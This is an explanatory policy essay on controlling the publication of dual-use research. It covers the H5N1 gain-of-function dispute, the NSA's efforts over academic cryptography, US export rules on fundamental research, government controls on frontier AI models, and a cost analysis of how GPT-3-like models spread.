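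The Erasmus Medical Center, Fouchier's employer, took the government to court on principle. European controls exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier said his work qualified. But he had also described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which sounds more like applied research. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity expert interviewed by Arms Control Law, thought Fouchier had been inconsistent.

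A court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. It found that publishing without a licence would have broken European rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in July 2015 because Erasmus had received its licence and so had nothing to sue over. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government could demand a licence. Van der Bruggen said that people generally assumed scientists still had to ask for one.

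He also pointed out that export law fits publishing badly. A scientist who published in a Dutch journal might not formally need a licence, even though readers worldwide could have the article within minutes. It was also unclear what the rules meant for conference talks or emails. Fouchier had presented his first results in Malta before anyone raised the question.

### What the Soviet programme took from Western journals

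In 2011, the American board was concerned about misuse by anyone with malicious intent, and much of the public argument was about terrorists. The Soviet Union offers better evidence of what a state can do with published biology. It ran a very large secret biological weapons programme until the early 1990s, in breach of a 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how far the Soviet Union had fallen behind in genetics after the state spent decades backing the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and persecuting biologists who rejected them. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, helped persuade Soviet leaders to pay for a new weapons programme based on molecular biology. Western research gave him evidence of what the field could do. He may have cared at least as much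 about reviving Soviet biology as about weapons, and the military had money for it. Soviet officials also wrongly suspected that the United States had secretly continued the weapons programme that President Nixon ended in 1969.

Western papers therefore helped Soviet scientists win support, much as documents about successful Western projects did in Soviet engineering. The programme's scientists also kept following Western research, but turning what they read into weapons was much harder. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former weapons scientists, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a programme's results depended more on tacit knowledge and managers' ability to keep skilled teams together than on access to information or materials.

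One of her examples is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. It had written instructions from another Soviet facility, but it still needed experienced staff from elsewhere in the programme and several years of work. Those instructions were secret and written for colleagues, so a foreign journal article would presumably have been much less helpful. The secrecy rules that hid the programme from foreigners made matters worse by also keeping its scientists from learning from one another.

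Western papers probably did more to influence what the Soviet programme attempted than to shorten the work. This may be less reassuring now than in the 1980s. Kemp's argument about centrifuges could also apply to biology, because a growing civilian industry has since trained many people in skills that were once rare.

### Reviewing proposals instead

After the H5N1 dispute, American policy moved steadily towards reviewing research at the proposal stage, when reviewers can still stop the work. They can do little about an experiment's findings once the manuscript is finished. The drawback of reviewing a proposal is that they have to guess what the experiment will find.

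The board drew this lesson in March 2012, when it said that scientists and officials should identify dual-use problems early in the research, well before a manuscript is ready. As the board met, the government released its first oversight policy for such research, which required federal agencies to look for risky projects among those they already funded and those they were considering. A 2014 policy gave universities a formal role in the reviews. Guidance issued in 2017 called for a special review, before funding, of proposals for research that could create more dangerous versions of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In 2024 the government combined these rules into a single policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

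The day before, President Trump signed an executive order replacing it. The order called for a new policy and suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" work, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways.

The result was the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of gain-of-function research if the work could seriously harm society. A single independent board is to review proposals that might fall into these categories, normally within 90 days. Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposals do, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. Researchers or universities that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

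In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He writes for a group that campaigns against risky virology, but his reading is plausible because the banned categories include making a biological agent more transmissible.

The H5N1 case also shows how early review can fail, because Fouchier's project had already passed it. Van der Bruggen said that Fouchier had followed Dutch and American rules from the funding stage onwards, and had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Although his success surprised his own group, he had applied for money to find out whether H5N1 could become airborne, so a reviewer could have asked at the start what should happen if it could. Apparently nobody settled this before the manuscript was written.

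The 2026 policy tries to deal with unexpected results by requiring researchers to keep checking their work. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A dangerous virus might already exist by then, but far fewer people would know how the researchers made it than after a conference talk and two rounds of journal review.

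The policy devotes only one short paragraph to publication, which suggests that journals could review risky manuscripts more strictly but does not require them to. The stronger measures apply earlier. Researchers must consider the risks of the information they expect to produce, and the safeguards they propose can include telling journals before submitting a paper.

The policy also bans federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", and for research elsewhere abroad that involves institutions or individuals of concern. This can limit a rival state's access to American money and to skills gained through collaboration, but the state can still read whatever permitted projects publish. Privately funded research remains largely outside the ban, and the government would need new legislation to cover all of it, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November. Purely computational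 work is also exempt unless it involves one of these foreign entities, although the White House plans to monitor the use of AI in biology.

Critics of the policy focused on its harm to useful research. The American Society for Microbiology said that stopping such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the wording was so unclear that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) includes his comments and reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 would stay paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

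How much research the ban stops will depend on guidance from the funding agencies. One part of the policy gives them 120 days to issue it, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. Research that might fall under the ban remains suspended until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new review system is in place.

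## Cryptography and the American rule on publishing research

Since 1985 the American government's rule for most of the university research it funds has been to either classify it or leave researchers free to publish it. The rule helps explain why officials could only ask the H5N1 researchers to cut their methods. It grew partly out of a dispute in the late 1970s over cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, which governments had until then kept largely to themselves.

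### The letter to the engineers

With older codes, two parties must share a secret key before they can write to each other safely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for strangers to agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap. This was the start of public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic.

For example, a bank and a customer who want to create a shared secret key first openly agree on two numbers, 5 and 23. The bank secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the sixth power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The customer secretly picks 7, does the same and sends 17. The bank then raises 17 to the sixth power, and the customer raises 8 to the seventh. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 12, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 8 and 17 but needs one of the secret powers to work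 out the key. If the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find one in a reasonable time.

Readers could use the paper's technique with a computer and some care, without special materials or test facilities. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to an internal NSA account that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes in a history for Stanford's alumni magazine, the agency regarded the technique as classified. But it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had found it without access to secret material.

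In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium on it. He warned that articles on encryption might break arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee later found he had acted on his own initiative.

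Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal and that the university would defend him in court, but couldn't go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised against letting the students speak, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. In October Hellman presented the students' papers while they stood on the stage with him. The government took no action.

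The NSA also read research plans. It reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, and approved one from Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Rivest used the money to develop RSA, another public-key system, with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. An NSA history says his proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The NSA employed some of the world's best cryptographers, so a foreign government would probably not have learned much from the same plan. It could have learned more from the finished method, which the three inventors described in a technical report. They offered the report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests.

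### The British had it first

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had already found the main ideas. James Ellis argued in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible. Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's in 1974. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997.

Academics published Williamson's idea about two years after he had it, and Cocks's about four years after. So British secrecy couldn't have kept either method from a foreign government any longer than that, and a foreign agency with good mathematicians might have found them sooner without telling anyone. Other secrets may last longer, because public-key cryptography needed little equipment and the spread of computers was giving people outside government a reason to look for it.

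Publication seems to have done less damage than the NSA feared. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director in the week of Meyer's letter, told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had projected, because there was little demand for encryption outside governments. Hellman added that people who use strong encryption often make mistakes that let intelligence agencies read their messages. Inman had no obvious reason to play down a danger he had once tried to avert, but the evidence that would confirm his account is secret.

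### Voluntary review

Inman first sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but it had no chance in Congress. In 1980 he told the NSF that publishing the likely results of new projects proposed by Rivest and Adleman would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the NSA might fund the projects instead. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified. The NSF funded both men, but required Adleman to give it up to 60 days to review any results that might need classifying. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest and negotiated different wording.

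Meanwhile, a committee of academics and the NSA's general counsel looked for a compromise. The committee rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and so couldn't judge how much secrecy the agency needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, three of them chosen by the President's science adviser. Authors would not have to accept the result.

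George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, was the only member to dissent. In 1978 the Patent Office had ordered him to keep his encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. It withdrew the order after protests. He feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, raised concerns about two, and resolved those concerns with the authors. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might reach a journal's reviewers before NSA staff could object. The review system lasted about a decade. Inman said it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

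The NSA had more influence over which encryption people used. When IBM designed a national standard in the 1970s, the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and IBM and the NSA compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a code-breaker trying every key had 1/256 as many to test as with 64 bits.

### The Corson report and Directive 189

By the early 1980s, officials were also worried about Soviet collection of American technology, including NASA's shuttle documents. The Defense Department and the NSF paid for a study by a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The National Academies published the panel's findings in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

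The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had gained a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of it came from universities and open scientific communication. The Pentagon later found that most of the documents the Soviets collected were unclassified. The two findings are compatible because contractor studies and NASA manuals are much closer to a finished machine than a typical university paper is. The panel was more concerned about the know-how that visitors gain by working on a project for a long time.

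It recommended no restrictions on university research unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

- It is developing quickly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

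Today, with China in place of the Soviet Union, a new AI training method could plausibly meet the first three. The fourth is harder to meet because Chinese laboratories develop their own methods, and an American laboratory can't know which ones they have already found and kept secret.

For research that met all four criteria but did not justify classification, the panel would have allowed mild restrictions in contracts. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from a project or take 60 days to request changes to a paper, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel doubted that the NSA's voluntary system would work in other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject because it used cryptography in its own work.

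President Reagan adopted a stricter version of the panel's view three years later. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189, states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. It covers federally funded research at universities and laboratories when scientists would ordinarily publish and share the results. If national security requires control, the funding agency must use classification, and should decide whether to do so before it awards the money. Requiring classification left little room for the panel's mild restrictions.

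The directive makes an exception for controls "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called this a loophole. According to a memorandum sent to cabinet officers with the directive, agencies could still control unclassified information where a law expressly allowed it. Export law was an obvious law for agencies to use, so researchers also needed protection in the export rules.

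Classification has also been hard to use in practice. Donovan, who used to oversee research security at the White House science office, writes in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (2026) that nobody at the NSF or the National Institutes of Health has the authority to classify new information as secret. They have to refer it to another agency, and he has heard that they almost never do. He also accepts that there are few known cases of harm from early-stage research getting out, so the lack of referrals may not have mattered much yet.

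### When an AI method falls outside export control

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export rules for dual-use technology. These can apply even when nothing leaves the country, because telling a foreign colleague in California about a controlled technology can count as an export. The exclusion for research is in section 734.8 of the regulations, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. A laboratory can apply it in four steps:

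1. Did the technology or software come out of research in science, engineering or mathematics?
2. Do researchers ordinarily publish the results of such work and share them broadly?
3. Are the researchers free of any restrictions they accepted for commercial or national security reasons?
4. Do they intend to publish this particular technology or software?

If all the answers are yes, the regulations do not apply to it. The exclusion covers only what the research produces. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from an American national laboratory, points out that controlled technology the team uses stays controlled.

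Suppose a university team finds a way to train a model with half the usual computing power and plans to publish it. The team can explain the method to a Chinese doctoral student before the paper comes out. If a company paid for the work and the team agreed to keep part of the method confidential, the exclusion would no longer cover that part.

A company that finds the same method and keeps it as a trade secret fails the third and fourth steps, so the method comes under the export regulations. Whether the company needs a licence to share it depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and employer, and what the recipient will do with it, according to Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026).

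If the company posts the full method online for anyone to read and pass on, it no longer matters whether the work was fundamental research. Under section 734.7 (eCFR, *Published*), unclassified technology falls outside the regulations once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. A state-funded laboratory in Beijing can then use the method without anyone breaking American export law.

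The government can make exceptions to this. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) still controls certain files that a machine tool can use directly to make a firearm, even after someone posts them online. A similar rule could cover AI weights, since they are also ready to use. A rule for training methods, which people explain in papers and lectures, would be harder to write.

### New pressure on universities

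Directive 189 is still in force, but Mayer Brown, a law firm, sees signs that the government is narrowing the protection for open research, mainly because of China. Its account from March 2026 mixes measures already in force with bills that may never pass:

| Status in March 2026 | Measure | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| In force | NSF rules on foreign talent-recruitment programmes | Who can receive grants |
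| In force | Education Department portal for foreign funding | What universities must report |
| Enacted | BIOSECURE Act | Which biotechnology suppliers federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients can use |
| Proposed | Protecting American Research and Talent Act | Federal money for fundamental research with certain foreign institutions, including Chinese universities that do defence work |
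| Proposed | DETERRENT Act | Wider reporting of foreign gifts and contracts |
| Not enacted | Amendment to the 2026 defence bill | Tracking some Pentagon-funded researchers after they leave a university |

These measures affect funding, partners and paperwork, but would not restrict what researchers may publish. They can still reduce how much a foreign state learns from working with American scientists. One weakness, Donovan points out, is that a researcher whom an agency turns away over foreign ties still has the idea, and now has a reason to offer it to another government.

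### Controls on AI models

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a rule on exporting the weights of the most advanced AI models. Companies would have needed a licence to send many of these weights abroad if training the model had taken at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule did not cover weights that a developer had published. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

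The same administration took a different approach a year later, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It is voluntary and focuses on models that could help carry out cyberattacks. Government agencies use a classified set of tests to choose the models.

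On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", as quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Mythos 5 was the company's most powerful model, and Fable 5 was a public version with reduced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Officials had learned that users could get around the safeguards. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone.

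HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the lost access, but Anthropic negotiated. On 26 June the government restored access for a limited group of users, and on 30 June it eased the controls further. HSF Kramer says the first step covered only Mythos 5 and the second freed both models. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, the first step covered both models and the second freed Fable 5. Both accounts agree that the government then lifted the controls on both models, and it had done so by early July.

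The 2025 rule would have controlled the transfer of unpublished weights. The 2026 order covers the government's access to models, and the letter covered foreigners' access to two finished products. None of them would have stopped a company from publishing how it trained a model. A foreign laboratory that couldn't use Fable 5 in June could still have read any paper Anthropic had released about its training. But access does matter for copying, because it makes distillation possible.

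The letter also covered less inside Anthropic than its wording might suggest. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, notes that the letter named only two models. Foreign employees could apparently still use a stronger model that the company had not yet announced, and keep learning how to train the next one.

### The case for classifying AI research

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the government should control research methods as well as finished models, because published research can help a rival state or a dangerous group build its own models. They compare algorithmic advances to nuclear science and take the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. Under that act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government.

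The nuclear record gives only limited support to the idea that secrecy keeps a technology from spreading. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and no terrorist group is known to have one, but the scarcity of fissile material could explain much of that even if the designs had been public. The case for secrecy may be stronger in AI, because a better training method can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

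The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts almost never allow a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on publishing something before it appears. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop The New York Times from printing a classified study. According to Mark and Scher, that case requires the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Officials who mark a document secret must still persuade a judge to enforce that secrecy.

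In 1979 the government persuaded a federal court to block an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which a magazine called The Progressive planned to publish. A newspaper then published a letter on the subject, and the government dropped the case, so the higher courts never decided whether the ban was lawful.

In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a court agreed that his source code was speech. The ruling does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not weights, which only a machine can use. If they are right, the government would have the weakest legal grounds for restricting the knowledge that classification is meant to protect. It might have a stronger case against a company than against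 a university, because courts may protect commercial research less.

Writing in September 2025, Mark and Scher could not cite a demonstrated case of destruction by AI. Anthropic's Mythos has since reportedly found flaws in widely used computer systems that human experts had missed for decades, so the government would have more evidence to show a judge today. But it would still have to prove that a particular paper would cause immediate harm, which is much harder than proving that a finished model is dangerous.

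Classification would also be hard to run. The ordinary system covers information the government owns, produces or controls, so a method a company developed with its own money usually falls outside it. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law, and worry that agencies could not write rules fast enough to keep up with AI. Reviewers would face thousands of papers a year, and a training secret that fits in a sentence could leak in conversation before anyone reviewed it.

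Staffing may be the hardest problem. The America First Policy Institute estimates that more than half of the researchers at leading AI companies are foreign nationals. Most would need special permission to keep working on classified methods, and some would leave. Donovan adds that start-ups and small universities often can't afford to vet their staff, so they would lose access to the research. He also recalls Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of America's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In the 1950s the US government detained Qian because it suspected him of communist sympathies, then deported him to China, where he built the country's missile and space programmes.

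## The GPT-3 paper and the state-backed models that followed

In May 2020 the American company OpenAI published a paper online about its new language model, GPT-3. Foreign readers needed no export licence to use the paper. By August 2022, government-supported projects in China and France had announced four models of comparable size, and the developers' papers show some of what they took from OpenAI.

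A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a model with 175 billion parameters, or weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Given a few examples of a new task, such as translation, it could often do the task without further training.

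The paper's most valuable finding may have been that models improved smoothly with size. OpenAI trained eight of them, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Other researchers had recently argued from disappointing results on one reading test that vastly expanding hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 beat the previous best score on that test by eight percentage points. A company deciding whether to spend millions on a bigger model now had an example of one that worked.

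### What a replicator still had to supply

| Part | What it is for | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Determines how the model turns text into a prediction | The design of its earlier model, GPT-2, with one stated change |
| Sizes | Set how much the model can learn | The number and width of the layers in all eight models |
| Training settings | Control how quickly the model learns; bad values can ruin a run | The main values for each model |
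| Data | The text the model learns from | Sources, proportions and filtering method, but not the text |
| Code | Runs the training across many chips | Nothing |
| Weights | The finished model | Nothing, though customers could use GPT-3 through an online service |

Anyone trying to replicate GPT-3 therefore needed text, software, chips and people. OpenAI had filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes. Readers knew roughly how the filter worked, but they had to collect and clean their own text.

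The software was harder. A model this large doesn't fit on one chip. Just storing PanGu-α, a Chinese model with 200 billion parameters, took about 750 gigabytes, when a chip held 30 to 40. Engineers have to divide the model among many chips and keep them all busy, because a chip waiting for data costs as much as one that is working. Brown and colleagues covered this work in a few sentences.

Mistakes were also expensive to fix. OpenAI found a bug that had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, but training the model again would have cost too much. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where one participant compared the work to a particle accelerator experiment, which needs many people with different skills.

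### How similar models spread

The fullest account of what happened next is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier. By September 2022, he had found 13 publicly known models that predicted text in the same way as GPT-3 and had taken at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He also did nine case studies, which included GPT-3 itself and two models that did not meet his definition.

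Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research and consulted about 30 experts. He warns that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition without much hard evidence. His numbers are his own judgements, and the ranges are his 90% intervals.

DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. DeepMind had started building larger language models before the paper came out, so the seven months were not simply the time it took to copy GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so outsiders could not have known how quickly it had caught up.

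The first successful declared replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took about 23 months. Meta published it in May 2022, and Cottier counted it as a success because its average accuracy on 14 tests was only about 2% worse than GPT-3's. In January 2023 he added that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall. If so, even a large company that set out to copy GPT-3 from the published description did not quite match it.

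The other declared attempt came from EleutherAI, an unfunded collective whose members mostly worked on the project part-time. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a much weaker model with 20 billion parameters. One passage in Cottier's study gives its training compute as about three times GPT-3's. This is a slip. His figures are 9.3 × 10²² operations for GPT-NeoX-20B and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, so it used about a third as much. (A footnote elsewhere gives an even lower figure, about a sixth.)

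### What the published details were worth

Cottier estimates that publishing the settings of a model like GPT-3 saves a replicator 8% of its total compute cost (1% to 20%). For a project like Meta's, that is roughly $440,000.

He started with the share of a project's compute used to find good settings, which laboratories usually do by training many smaller models and looking for a pattern. An industry researcher told him the share was perhaps 10%, while his own first guess was 35%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which makes about 16%, and then halved the result because a replicator could have started from settings that other groups had published. He was right to allow for those alternatives, but the size of the reduction was a guess.

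His estimates of time saved are also rough. He gives two different figures for EleutherAI, which used GPT-3's settings because it couldn't afford to search for its own.

| Information | Who would benefit | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's settings, which OpenAI published | EleutherAI | Two weeks (0 to 6 weeks) or one month (0 to 3 months) |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | EleutherAI | Two months (1 to 6 months) |
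| The same code | Meta | Two weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| A large enough dataset and the code to prepare it, if available | EleutherAI | Four weeks (1 to 10 weeks) |
| Knowledge that GPT-3 existed | DeepMind and Google | Six months (1 to 18 months) |

Code would have helped EleutherAI more than Meta because Meta had more engineers and more experience. This is an exception to the pattern that the strongest programmes gain the most from a document. Working code is easier to use than a description, so a weak team can gain more from it than a strong one.

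Neither settings nor code would have replaced experience. Cottier illustrates its value with a simple model of a project's compute budget, B:

B = K × Q × P × D ÷ U

Q is the number of operations in the final training run, and P is the rental price per operation on a chip running at full speed. D is the fraction of the rental price that the team pays. U is the fraction of full speed that its chips achieve. K allows for tests and failed runs, so K = 2 means the whole project uses twice as much compute as the final run.

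At 2022 prices, Q × P for GPT-3 was about $0.8 million. Cottier supposes that a leading laboratory could manage K = 2 and U = 0.5, and that its own chips would cost it 30% of the rental price (D = 0.3). Its budget would be $0.8 million × 2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or about $1 million. A less experienced team might have K = 5, U = 0.3 and D = 0.63, for a budget of about $8.6 million.

Cheaper access to chips accounts for about a third of that ninefold difference, on a multiplicative scale. The rest is a fourfold difference in K ÷ U, which depends heavily on skill. Cottier chose the model's inputs himself and was 70% confident in its broad implications. But even if skill matters only half as much as he supposes, its effect is far larger than the 8% he attributes to published settings.

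Much of this skill, such as knowing which tests a team can safely skip, is tacit. Cottier thinks a core team needs at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told him that her team learned by training smaller models first and spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those conversations gave outsiders some of the knowledge that OpenAI's paper had left out.

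### Why the copy cost a seventh as much

Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) and OPT-175B's cost $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). That is a sevenfold fall in two years, although the intervals allow for a fall of anywhere from twofold to twentyfold.

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chip. Meta used its successor, the A100, which cost about the same to rent. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second, compared with the V100's 125 trillion, which would cut the cost by a factor of 2.5. It also comes with up to 80 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, so a model fits on fewer chips. Cottier concludes that the A100 can be up to six times as efficient, in which case everything else would account for a factor of only about 1.2.

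Six is probably too high for the chip alone. Meta reportedly ran its chips at 47% of full speed and OpenAI at 21%, a ratio of 2.2. The extra memory may explain part of that difference, but better software may too. Meta used Megatron-LM, a free Nvidia program for training very large models. Nvidia's engineers and their colleagues had also published a paper in April 2021 on combining different ways of dividing a model among chips. Better chips therefore explain a factor of between 2.5 and 6 of the sevenfold fall.

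OpenAI's paper contributed very little to this. A rival who waited two years would have had the cheaper chips anyway. Nvidia, which sells the chips, also had a commercial reason to help people train large models on them.

A later paper was worth much more to anyone short of compute. In March 2022 DeepMind published a formula for how a model's prediction error depends on its size and the amount of text it learns from. According to the formula, GPT-3 was much too large for its 300 billion tokens of text. Cottier worked out that a model with 15 billion parameters and about 1.2 trillion tokens should reach the same error. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

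- GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ operations
- The smaller model: 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ operations

DeepMind's paper cut the compute needed by a factor of three, while OpenAI's published settings had saved perhaps 8%. It also showed that anyone who copied GPT-3's ratio of model size to training data was wasting a lot of compute.

### What the governments contributed

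The first of the four state-backed models was PanGu-α, published in April 2021. The paper, *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), acknowledges support from Huawei, Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-sponsored research institute in Shenzhen.

They took at least two things from OpenAI's paper. One was GPT-3's general architecture, which they chose partly because GPT-3 had worked and partly because of their own early experiments. Some designs learn slowly or fail altogether at very large sizes. The other was OpenAI's method of scoring web pages for quality. But they had to collect their own Chinese text, and they trained the model on up to 2,048 of Huawei's chips with Huawei's software. OpenAI's code, written for Nvidia chips, would have needed a lot of adapting.

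Zeng and colleagues wrote that the model was still improving when they stopped training it. It is less clear how far it fell short of GPT-3. Cottier thinks it used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute because it was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, but multiplying the training steps by the batch sizes in the developers' own table gives about 400 billion. He also dates the end of training to around October 2020, but that is too early because the training text included web pages collected up to December. The Chinese team therefore finished between seven and eleven months after OpenAI's paper.

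Baidu, a private company, led the next project. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) described a Chinese model with 260 billion parameters. Four of the researchers worked at Peng Cheng Laboratory, which also provided computing support. The team cited GPT-3 as evidence that larger models could do much more, which gave them a reason to build a bigger one, but they based its design on Baidu's earlier ERNIE models, which learned from structured collections of facts as well as text.

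In France, two public research bodies gave more than $3 million worth of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer to BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. The AI company Hugging Face started the project and seems to have done the most to develop the model, with help from hundreds of researchers. The project used Nvidia's Megatron-LM software, and the engineering contributors listed in *BLOOM* (2022) include two of its creators, Mohammad Shoeybi and Jared Casper.

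The Chinese state had a smaller part in GLM-130B, a model developed at Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu.AI and announced in August 2022. *GLM-130B* (2022) acknowledges support from China's natural science foundation and Zhipu.AI. According to Cottier, Zhipu.AI paid for the training compute. The project's leader also had a post at a government-sponsored AI academy in Beijing. An appendix to the paper records what the team learned from its successes and failures, including some of the know-how that OpenAI's paper had left out.

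OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights gave some of these groups a reason to build their own models. Zeng and colleagues complained that GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI's service and worked mainly in English. BLOOM's organisers said they wanted to give universities and small companies a model they could study. Withholding the weights prevented direct copying but also helped persuade the French state to pay for a substitute.

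Cottier concludes that governments preferred to support organisations that already had the skills. He was 85% confident that no state laboratory had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model by itself. One plausible reason is that government jobs are less attractive to the best AI engineers. He could study only public models, and he accepts that an intelligence agency might have built one in secret.

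Sber, a bank majority-owned by the Russian state, came closer to copying the published design. Its researchers wrote that they had reproduced GPT-3's architecture using GPT-2's code. But their model, with only 13 billion parameters, lacked the scale that made GPT-3 impressive, and Cottier judged it much weaker.

### Computing power and attention

Cottier thinks compute was the main barrier to building such models. He estimates that an average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (range 3 to 81). CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its hardware, lent EleutherAI the chips to train its model at no charge. One of the model's lead developers said the team could probably have replicated GPT-3 with more chips. Cottier doubted this, but he also considers donated compute one of the main reasons small groups caught up.

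Cottier guesses that most states could have afforded the few million dollars of compute. They still had to decide that a language model was worth building, get enough chips and find a capable team. Finding people with the right experience is harder than salaries suggest.

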